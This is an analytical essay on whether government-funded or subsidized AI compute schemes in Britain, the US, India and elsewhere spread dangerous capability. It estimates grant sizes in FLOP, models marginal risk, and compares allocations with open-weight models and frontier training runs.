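# Does Subsidized and Public AI Compute Spread Dangerous Capability?

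## Public AI compute and how it is allocated

Public AI compute is AI computing capacity that a government owns, funds or subsidizes and grants to outside users, mostly university researchers and small firms. Training a modern AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, which few universities can afford. Britain, the European Union, the United States, India and others now run schemes to supply them. Their stated aims are scientific and economic, but if dangerous AI depends partly on computing power, the schemes might also increase the number of people or states that can build or run it.

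When a university team receives 100,000 free GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), the risk that matters is the marginal risk, meaning the risk with the grant minus the risk without it. If the team would otherwise have rented the same chips, the grant changes little except who pays. If the team could not otherwise have done the work, the marginal risk depends on what 100,000 GPU-hours can do and on who the team is.

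### What the computing power is for

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The text enters the model as tokens, each about the length of a short word. Developers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

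Most of that total goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, a later stage, a developer trains the model further on much less data, for example to make it follow instructions or specialize in chemistry. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Each answer costs little, but the total cost is high for a service with many users.

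Someone who wants a capable model does not have to pre-train one. The developers of an open-weight model publish its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, a model download page, offers the parameters, the training data and the training recipes, along with a few lines of code to run the model. A team with an open-weight model and a modest grant can go straight to fine-tuning or inference. However, it can get a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date, this way only if a frontier developer chooses to publish one.

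### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Governments hand out GPU-hours, while researchers and legislators compare models in FLOP, so a conversion between the two is necessary. It starts from a standard rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count.

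Apertus supplies the second half of the conversion. The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration of the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, trained it on a public supercomputer called Alps and released it in September 2025. Its developers report in *Apertus*, the paper that describes the model, that the larger version has 70 billion parameters and that they trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives

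6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The production run for this version lasted about three months and used just over 6 million GPU-hours. Dividing the run's total FLOP by its GPU-hours gives about 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour.

An independent figure suggests this is about right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus supercomputer at 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second from 200,000 H100-class chips, the same generation as those in Alps. That is 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. By these numbers, the Apertus run achieved a little under 30% of the peak, which is normal because chips in a large run spend much of their time idle while they wait for data or for other chips to finish.

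The conversion is a round number and can easily be off by a factor of two or three. Newer chips do more computation per hour. The Swiss team had to do extra engineering before its machine, which was designed for general scientific work, could sustain a training job of this size, and a less experienced team would get less out of each hour. Test runs and failed attempts use compute in addition to the production run.

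The opening grant converts to about 10^23 FLOP, and whether that is a lot depends heavily on what the team uses it for.

- For pre-training it is little. It covers a sixtieth of the Apertus run, or a model of 7 billion parameters trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Colossus, as it stood in March 2025, would have delivered 100,000 GPU-hours in thirty minutes.
- For fine-tuning it is a lot. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million further tokens, the text of roughly a thousand books, takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 42 GPU-hours. Small jobs use chips badly, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the grant would pay for more than 200 such runs.
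- For inference it is enough to run a small public service. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes how this organization, which hosts Apertus for anyone to chat with, set aside over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in more than five countries to support it.

A grant that is negligible next to a frontier training run can provide ample compute for altering or running a model that someone else has trained. Whether public allocations are "too small to matter" therefore depends on whether they are used to train, alter or run a model.

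### Four kinds of scheme

The oldest arrangement is free time on a public machine. Britain offers this through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page lists two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge; earlier documents also mention Dawn, an older Cambridge machine. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives Isambard-AI's size as 5,448 Nvidia chips, which would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran continuously. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits over £1 billion to making AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its member states jointly buy supercomputers, grants time on its machines in much the same way.

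A government can also act as a broker. The US National Science Foundation started the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. The pilot matches researchers with time on federally funded machines and with cloud credits and other services that technology companies donate.

India mainly subsidizes the price of compute. Under the IndiaAI Mission, private providers rent chips to approved users, and the government pays part of the hourly rate. Vouchers that a firm can spend with a cloud company of its choice work similarly.

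The fourth kind consists of new clusters built with state money, and these are much larger, at or near the scale that frontier developers use. HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi company, announced plans for one in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public table of AI supercomputers, lists the project as a mix of public and private, with a planned capacity of up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Epoch AI marks these details as uncertain.

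The schemes differ in who can see what a user does. With a public machine, the institution that checks applicants typically runs the computer too, or a close partner does. With credits or subsidized prices, an official approves the user but a private company runs the jobs. When a national company builds its own cluster, there may be no outside body deciding who uses it.

### How large the grants are

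Grants vary in size by a factor of more than a hundred, so it helps to sort them into three tiers. A small grant is up to 10^5 GPU-hours, or about 10^23 FLOP. A large grant is between 10^5 and 10^6 GPU-hours, and a flagship allocation is more than 10^6 GPU-hours, or 10^24 FLOP. The university team's 100,000 GPU-hours are at the top of the small tier.

The maximum award under the British routes ranges from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours through the "Gateway" route, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* notice. Small and medium-sized firms can get up to 20,000 through "Rapid Access". The "Innovator" route, which closed in January 2026, gave 50,000 to 150,000. UKRI has also run a call for six-month projects of 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours each. The UK government's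 *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project.

| Grant or run | GPU-hours | Period of use | Approximate FLOP | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | up to 10^22 | small |
| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | up to 2 × 10^22 | small |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | 5 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | small to large |
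| UKRI call for six-month projects | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | 2 × 10^23 to 10^24 | large |
| AI open access call | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 5 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^24 | small to flagship |
| Apertus, 70-billion version | over 6 million | about 3 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | flagship |

The FLOP column assumes H100-class chips and the efficiency of the Apertus run. Several British calls have offered the same number of hours on either of two machines with different chips, but an hour on Dawn's Intel processors, for instance, may not provide the same amount of compute as an hour on Isambard-AI.

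Flagship grants are necessarily few. The open access call had an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year and enough for five projects at the maximum award or 160 at the minimum. Even a project with the maximum award would not have the whole machine. Its 1.4 million GPU-hours, spread evenly over a year, would keep 160 chips busy, about 3% of the total, and the call imposes usage quotas over the life of each project.

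### How applicants get them

The rules of the open access call show what a government knows about users before it grants them compute time. Applicants must work in Britain, and the lead of an academic project must hold a post at lecturer level or above. The application names every team member who will use the machine. After UKRI checks eligibility, each applicant reviews up to five competing proposals, assigned so that the applicant's scores can't affect the ranking of their own proposal. The scores sort the proposals into three bands. The top band has priority, and proposals in the middle band may receive time through a partly random draw. UKRI and the responsible government department make the final decision.

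Companies that receive compute time must fund part of the project themselves. For a small company, the compute may make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of industrial research or a feasibility study, and at most 45% for experimental development. The caps are ten percentage points lower for medium-sized companies.

Two of the scoring criteria bear directly on marginal risk. Reviewers look for an opportunity that "would not be possible without access to the AIRR" and for evidence that the applicant's progress depends on getting more compute. The call is therefore designed to select compute-constrained actors, meaning those who would gain a capability if they had more compute and nothing else changed. This weakens the argument that a grantee could have rented the chips elsewhere. However, applicants have a strong incentive to overstate their need, and the work they lack compute for is nearly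 always ordinary science.

The call covers safety under a criterion on "ethical or responsible research and innovation", where applicants explain how they will manage such concerns. None of the criteria mentions hazardous AI capabilities by name, although engineering biology is among the call's priority fields. Other applicants review each proposal. A reviewer might well notice a worrying biology project, but may work in an unrelated field such as fusion or materials.

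Some routes also release the hours in stages. Under its guidance for the Innovator route, UKRI withheld the full award from applicants without an earlier grant until they had shown that their use was feasible, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This was meant to avoid waste, but it also gave the operator a reason to look at what a project was doing before most of its time became available.

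### Who uses the British resource

In November 2026 the British government published an evaluation of the AIRR's set-up and first phase of operation that it had commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon 2026) reports the main findings. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said that access had led to innovations or to new products or services, and the vast majority said that the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. Capacity met demand during the period, but the consultants saw signs that this was ending, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, had begun to allocate computing time to start-ups.

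The numbers have probably grown since. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users for Isambard-AI alone after a year of operation. The two counts cover different periods and different sets of users, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

The evaluation is useful for assessing danger mainly because it describes the users, who are hundreds of identifiable academic groups at known institutions. Its survey results are benefits reported by people who had received something valuable for free. They cannot show what the same groups would have done without the grant, and estimating marginal risk requires that comparison.

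Salmon also describes a separate government-commissioned study, by the consultancy Technopolis, that comes closer to that comparison. Almost half of the compute users it surveyed had access to local or private clusters, and industry used commercial clouds heavily. National facilities supplied just under a third of the compute that academics used and met about 15% of Britain's total demand for advanced compute. Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents users of the national machines.

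A bigger problem is that either Salmon's total for current British demand is wrong, or "demand" there means much more than actual use. The total is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, which would keep around 4 million chips running day and night. If national facilities met 15% of that, they would be supplying 5 billion hours or more, about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce. The 15% figure also deserves caution.

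### The public share of the world's AI supercomputers

The public sector now owns a small share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and Sanders's team found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public share fell below 20%. Public capacity still grew over that period, by a factor of 1.8 a year compared with 2.7 for the private sector, according to Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset.

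No complete register of AI supercomputers exists, so the researchers compiled their own from systematic web searches, company announcements and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. They included a system if its AI chips were on a single campus and if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at that time. The resulting dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. The sector shares are based on 470 of these systems.

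Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but the gaps are systematic. Google hardly publicizes where it deploys its in-house chips, which are all private, and omitting them makes the private share look too low. The 1% cut-off makes it look too high, because it excludes new university clusters below the threshold, which by March 2025 was equivalent to about 2,000 H100-class chips. Coverage is better for the largest systems, and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

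The shares also describe who owns the machines, not who uses them. When an Indian start-up rents chips at a subsidized price, or an American laboratory spends donated cloud credits, they are using public AI compute, but the hardware counts as private. A government supercomputer in the dataset, meanwhile, may spend most of its time on climate models or weapons physics and never run an outside AI project. The fall from 60% to 20% therefore shows that governments no longer own most of the hardware. It does not measure how much AI compute they give away, or whether the recipients could have found it elsewhere.

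## When subsidized compute adds a capable actor

A short formula sets out what would have to be true for a grant to add marginal risk. For each type of actor, such as university teams, start-ups, criminal groups or states,

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of actors of that type who can get the subsidy. The chance that one of them gains a particular dangerous capability is p₁ with the subsidy and p₀ without it. H is the expected harm once an actor has the capability, which is the chance of misuse, an accident or a theft multiplied by the damage. The total for the scheme is the sum across all types.

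Because the terms multiply, a large value for one can't make up for a value at or near zero for another. A scheme might give hundreds of academic teams a new capability, but the product stays small if almost none of them would misuse it or lose control of it. If a hostile state can already buy all the compute it needs, p₁ equals p₀ and the subsidy adds nothing, even if that state might do enormous harm.

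### Three conditions

Suppose a capability takes K FLOP to build. The actor can buy B FLOP with its own money, the grant supplies another G, and the actor already has the skills, data and equipment. Without the grant, the actor gets the capability if K is no more than B, or if someone has published a model that already has it. With the grant, the actor gets it if K is no more than B + G, or by the same download. The grant therefore makes a difference only when all of the following hold:

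1. The capability costs more compute than the actor can buy (K > B).
2. It costs no more than the allocation supplies, together with whatever the actor buys (K ≤ B + G).
3. No downloadable model already provides it.

An actor who downloads a model still needs compute to run it, and may need to alter it first. If the actor can't buy enough compute to do this, the download alone does not provide the capability, and K becomes the cost of running or altering the model instead of the cost of training one. For small jobs, the actor could usually have paid this cost without a subsidy.

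Real actors often lack more than compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that larger allocations help only people with the skill to use them. Business Standard (2026) spoke to start-up executives, researchers and infrastructure providers in India and similarly concluded that cheap chips alone are unlikely to close the country's gap in AI capability. For an actor without the skills, p₁ and p₀ are both close to zero, however large the grant.

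A team that would have rented the chips anyway gets no extra compute from a grant, but it can spend the money it saves on staff or laboratory equipment. If a lack of either was the main obstacle, free compute could add a capability to a team that was never short of compute. Rules that make companies fund part of the project, as the British ones do, reduce this effect but don't remove it.

### A team with $50,000 and a state with $100 million

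A team with $50,000 to spend on chips at $2.50 per GPU-hour can buy 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A grant of 100,000 GPU-hours brings the total to 120,000, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, six times as much. The grant could add any capability that requires an amount of compute between those two totals and that no open-weight model provides.

A state with $100 million can buy 40 million GPU-hours at the same price. That is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six training runs the size of the larger Apertus model. The same grant would increase the state's compute by a quarter of one percent, so it would make a difference only if a capability required slightly more compute than the state could already buy.

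Nobody knows K in advance, so the middle term is a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that K is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between 10^20 and 10^27 FLOP. The grant raises the team's compute sixfold, which covers about 0.78 of the range's seven factors of ten (10^0.78 is about 6), so the chance that K lies in the gap is 11%. For the state the chance is below 0.02%, about 700 times smaller. That ratio does not depend on where the range starts and ends, as long as it includes both the team's and the state's budgets.

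The 11%, however, becomes much smaller after accounting for the chance that an open-weight model already covers the capability and the chance that the team lacks something else. If open models cover 90% of such cases and one team in five has the necessary skills, 11% becomes 0.2%. If open models cover 99%, it becomes 0.02%. No one has measured these inputs, and H is even more uncertain. We can use this kind of argument to decide where to look (capable but poor actors, large grants and capabilities missing from open models), but not to establish how large the effect is.

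### What the chips cost to rent

The $2.50 in the example is slightly low for late 2026. In mid-October, completed rentals of H100 chips from specialist cloud companies averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour on one index (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53. Buyers who negotiate or commit to larger volumes often pay less than the advertised rate, so a small team renting on short notice would probably pay closer to $3.53.

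The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis provides a longer series in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with the firm's own surveys of contracts. Its composite price for an H100 was $6.62 in the second half of 2023, fell below $3 in the summer of 2025 and has since stayed near $2.80.

| H100 price used | Per GPU-hour | What $50,000 buys | Increase from a 100,000-hour grant |
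|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $2.50 | 20,000 hours | 6.0 times |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | 18,200 hours | 6.5 times |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | 14,200 hours | 8.1 times |
| Composite price, second half of 2023 | $6.62 | 7,600 hours | 14 times |

At October's prices, the grant is worth between $274,000 and $353,000. A criminal group with that much cash could buy the same compute without submitting a research proposal. The grant matters most to skilled researchers who struggle to raise money, including many university groups.

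Availability, as well as price, limits what an actor can buy. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100 capacity as sold out from February to April 2026, even though its composite price barely moved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to rapidly growing demand for Claude and open models, and to AI companies that had just raised money and wanted chips. The firm's price range for longer contracts rose from $1.50–2.05 in January to $2.10–2.70 in April. Other data show the increase continuing, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz putting the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

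During a shortage, a newcomer who wants a thousand chips next week may not be able to rent them at any price near the index. A government that has reserved capacity for its grantees is then supplying compute that the market is not. This strengthens the case that large grants add compute, but it matters much less for jobs that need eight chips for a weekend.

India's scheme is harder to compare because its headline price covers a mixture of chips. The government's press office, PIB, says that more than 38,000 high-end chips are available at ₹65 per hour. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that when IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the rates, the average bid from providers was ₹115.85 and the bid for high-end computing was about ₹150, compared with $2.50–3 (about ₹259) on the world market. A 40% subsidy reduces those bids to roughly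 ₹70 and ₹90, so the ₹65 figure looks like an average across chip types. A better guess for a high-end chip is ₹90, or about $1.04 at the minister's exchange rate. The team's $50,000 would buy about 48,000 GPU-hours at that price.

Some users pay much more. A price list in IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, dated March 2026, prices a machine with eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100, at about ₹3,176 per hour on demand, or ₹397 per chip. If the 40% subsidy still comes off that price, users pay ₹238 per chip, about what an H100 costs per hour on the open market. How much users save seems to depend on the chip and the contract.

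In the formula, a fixed number of free hours matters less the richer the actor is, but a 40% discount multiplies purchasing power by 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, whether the actor has $50,000 or $100 million, unless a quota limits how much they can buy. The largest beneficiary so far is Sarvam, an Indian start-up that received 4,096 H100s, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a project costing ₹246.71 crore (a crore is ten million), according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. If nearly all of the cost was chip rental at about ₹150 an hour, Sarvam got some 16 million GPU-hours, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times the largest award in the British open access call. The Indian government has since offered to pay the full cost for start-ups that build general-purpose models from scratch, leaving the subsidy for other work at 40%.

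Applicants for India's subsidized compute log in with a government digital identity and submit documents. Requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic monthly approval, while a committee examines larger ones, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). At October's world price, 5,000 H100-hours cost about $13,700, so a moderately funded bad actor could have bought the automatically approved amount anyway.

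### What anyone can download

A grant that gives an actor a capability they couldn't otherwise afford adds no marginal risk if they can download that capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

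For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. Kimi's score is considerably uncertain, with an interval from 148 to 159 that is wider than the average gap.

Other measurements disagree about the size of the lag, though all of them put it in months. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. This method measures the lag from the first closed model at the same level, and the best closed model at the time was further ahead. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month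 lag into seven or eight months. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months, so a team that tried to match today's best closed model with a six- or twelve-month British award would probably see an open-weight equivalent released before it finished. The team generally would not have enough compute either. Epoch AI estimates that several recent open-weight models each took 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest British award provides about a quarter to a third of that. Anyone who used it to train a general model from scratch would need unusually efficient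 methods to match the models already available for free.

The comparison comes from an older debate about open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors developed a framework for assessing those models' marginal risk, which is how much a released model adds to what existing tools already allow. For compute grants, the released model is now one of the existing tools, so a grant poses marginal risk only if it adds something to that model.

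Compute grants could still add capability in a few cases. Open-weight developers mostly build general models, so a specialized model, such as one trained on biological data that general developers leave out, may have no downloadable equivalent. An operation that runs thousands of copies of an open model needs compute in proportion to the number of copies, so six times the compute lets it run six times as many. Grants could also matter more if the few companies that publish expensive models stopped doing so, because the best free model would then fall further behind the frontier every month.

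### Proposals for screening grants

Heim and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, raised the question of misuse before the US resource existed. Their *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* recommended that the resource offer researchers pre-trained models as well as compute. Researchers would use the models through an API, which lets them send queries to a model on someone else's computer without receiving its parameters. Queries would count against their compute budgets.

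Part of the reasoning was economic. They cited an estimate that PaLM, then Google's leading language model, cost $9 million to $23 million to train, and calculated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of computing. Academics could therefore do a lot of useful work on large models without the means to build one. The other reason was control, since the operator of an API can monitor queries and restrict what users change, and academics could share models trained on the public resource without releasing the parameters to everyone.

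For compute itself, they proposed tiered review. Projects with small allocations would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the resource would make spot checks. Projects with the largest allocations would face an extended review, outside audits or attempts to make the model misbehave, and conditions on publication. They suggested setting the tiers as fractions of the compute used in the largest current training runs and varying them by field, because leading protein-folding models need far less compute than leading language models.

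Four years later, their forecast looks half right. They expected companies to become more reluctant to let others download large models, and the best models are now mostly available only through APIs. But models nearly as good are free to download months later, so restricting a model to an API controls misuse only if the model is more capable than the open ones or different in kind.

Tiers by size also need more justification than they usually get. Under the illustrative assumption above, where the compute a capability requires is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten, spreading a budget over many small grants adds more capable actors than concentrating it. For example, the British call could fund 160 awards of 50,000 hours or 5 of 1.4 million. For teams that can already buy 20,000 hours, the small awards cover about 0.54 of a factor of ten each and the large ones 1.85. Multiplied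 by the number of awards, that gives 87 for the small awards and 9 for the large ones. Tiering is still defensible because open models are most likely to already provide the capabilities that need little compute, and those that need more can probably do more damage. Neither reason applies to a hazardous narrow model that takes little compute to train, so setting different levels for different fields is an important part of the proposal.

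*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates wider access to the use and development of AI from wider control over it, and argues that wider access is not good in itself. Because limits on compute can stop malicious actors from building or modifying large models, the paper calls for a risk-benefit analysis before anyone provides significant compute, just as before an open release. But a grant is easier to control than a release, because it goes to a named recipient, runs out and can be withdrawn, whereas no one can recall a published model. An analysis as demanding as the one for a release would be excessive for most grants, unless the project plans to release its model.

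Sastry and colleagues treat compute grants as one way for governments to use control over compute to steer what gets built. Chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies, so a government can see who has them and deny them to others, which it can hardly do with data or algorithms. It can also give compute to some projects and not to others, and the paper mentions defences against cyber and biological attack as possible priorities. In the formula, such work lowers H for every actor, including those who never receive a grant, so a scheme can reduce risk overall.

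They also expect the vast majority of academic and nonprofit users to do beneficial work. But they point out that badly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields, and conclude that subsidized compute needs oversight too. They call allocation a blunt tool because it works only if officials can tell in advance which projects will be harmful. The British scoring criteria described earlier ask for very little information that would help officials predict this.

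Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, doubts that control over compute will remain this useful, because small models, open-weight models and training spread across many locations all make dangerous capabilities less dependent on large computers. If so, K falls over time, as it also does when algorithms improve. A grant then affects any one capability only for a limited period, which starts when the actor can afford the capability with the grant and ends when the actor can afford it alone.

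### People, methods and released models

The count so far includes only the people who receive the compute. A serious objection is that most of the effect may be on others. Funded projects train staff who later work elsewhere, and they publish methods and release models that anyone can use. If a scheme with a few hundred projects produces a model that the public can download, N rises from a few hundred to the number of people with internet access.

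Governments want models built with subsidized compute to be shared. In June 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced funding for computer access to support developers of open-source AI (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). India's AIKosh platform had 273 models for others to use by February 2026, according to PIB. One shortcoming of India's compute portal, according to the Takshashila Institution, is that it imposes no duty to share models. Heim and Anderljung, however, had warned that openly releasing models trained on a public resource could in some cases invite misuse.

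Seger and colleagues describe three cases that show how capability spreads. BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, came from a project that the French government funded and the company Hugging Face coordinated. More than 1,000 volunteers spent a year on the project, so it produced experienced people as well as a model. In the second case, Google researchers published a technique for imitating a visual style but withheld the code because of possible misuse. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the technique on the open model Stable Diffusion and published the result. In the third, Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week.

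The objection is right that a count of grantees misses something. The LLaMA leak also shows that a model can spread beyond a list of approved users. But of the three cases, only BLOOM received public money, and none shows how many people gained an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Estimating that number requires applying the formula to the users of the released model or method, as was done for the grantee, and the answer depends on what spreads.

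The indirect effect of released general models looks small at present. A model trained on a public grant gives other people a new capability only if it does something better than the best model they could already download, and companies with more compute set that standard. A specialized scientific model does not face the same competition. It may also be cheap enough to train on a modest award, and releasing it would give it to people who could not have built it themselves. Releasing such models is the indirect route that most deserves a check before publication, and the size of the grant is a poor guide to whether a model needs one.

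Methods are harder to assess. A technique that halves the compute needed for some capability halves K for everybody, including actors no grant committee would approve. If another laboratory would have found it six months later, the grant has brought the risk forward by six months. The technique also helps frontier developers and people who build defences, so it may barely change who is ahead even if it greatly reduces the compute needed.

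Trained people probably matter most to actors that lack skill rather than compute. A researcher who has learned to keep a training job running on a thousand chips can still use that knowledge at a company or in another country after the grant ends. However, commercial laboratories and ordinary doctoral programmes teach many of the same skills, and most people who learn them go on to legitimate work. Measuring what public compute adds would require following the later careers of grantees and comparable unsuccessful applicants. The partly random draw among middle-ranked proposals in the British open access call would provide an unusually good comparison group.

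## Calculating how far a public allocation lags the frontier

The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, so an allocation that is too small to build a dangerous model today may be large enough later. A rough estimate of the delay requires the size of the allocation, the size of the largest training runs and the speed at which training methods improve. Only the size of the allocation is well known.

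### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys a budget of b operations, and that budget produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the amount of computation hardware delivers per dollar, and f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a software flaw, and it appears once performance passes some threshold.

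Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect makes a fixed level of performance cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets developers train a better model on a fixed budget. Because the same improvement causes both effects, whatever helps a small team catch up with an old capability usually also helps the largest developers reach a new one.

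Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each of whom spends the same amount every year. At first, none can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, then the individual, and by that time the large investor's models are far better. A dangerous capability that needs high performance therefore tends to appear first at a few rich developers and to spread later, even if nobody leaks or publishes anything. Governments can use the delay to prepare defences.

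The order can break down if performance hits a ceiling, because the leaders stop gaining and everyone else catches up. It also need not hold for specialized models that take little compute to train, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The paper puts AlphaFold's training compute at 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. At the rate used here, that is about 100 GPU-hours, which even the smallest British award covers many times over.

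### Two different lags

To express the lag in years, let F be the training compute of the largest frontier run and P the compute in a public allocation. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of a, and the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of g.

In t years, reaching today's frontier performance will take F/a^t. The allocation is enough once that equals P, which gives

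wait = ln(F/P) / ln(a)

One can also look backwards and work out which past frontier model the allocation could match today. The largest run of s years ago used F/g^s, and s years of better methods have since made its performance cheaper by a factor of a^s. Setting F/(g·a)^s equal to P gives

age = ln(F/P) / ln(g·a)

Neither formula needs the shape of f_a, because both compare only the amounts of compute that give equal performance.

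For F, we can use the largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that g is about 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A common value for a is 3.

| Allocation | P in FLOP | F/P | Wait | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, the size of the Apertus run | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79 | 4.0 years | 1.6 years |
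| Small grant of 100,000 GPU-hours | 10^23 | 5,000 | 7.8 years | 3.1 years |

The two lags are easy to confuse. With these numbers, a flagship allocation could match a frontier model that was 1.6 years old, but it would take 4.0 years to match the current one. The second lag is longer because the allocation stays the same size. Better methods triple its effective compute each year, while the frontier's effective compute grows fifteenfold, with a factor of three from methods and a factor of five from added compute. The allocation therefore covers only ln(3)/ln(15), or about 0.4, of a year of frontier progress each year, so it takes 4.0 years to cover 1.6 years of progress. To avoid falling further behind, the allocation would have to grow fivefold every year.

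At a = 3, making an allocation ten times larger shortens the wait by only 2.1 years. Britain's planned twentyfold expansion would shorten it by 2.7 years if it all went into larger awards, but each year of fivefold growth at the frontier adds 1.5 years to the wait for the best model at that time. Cheaper hardware also shortens the wait if a government fixes its grants in money instead of hours. Epoch AI estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, which would cut the flagship's wait to 3.1 years.

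The wait also differs from the grant's marginal effect, which is how much sooner the recipient reaches a capability because of the grant. If the recipient can buy compute B and the grant adds G, that effect is ln((B + G)/B)/ln(a). At a = 3, a small grant brings the capability forward by 1.6 years for the earlier team with $50,000 and by less than a day for the state with $100 million.

### Which run counts as the frontier

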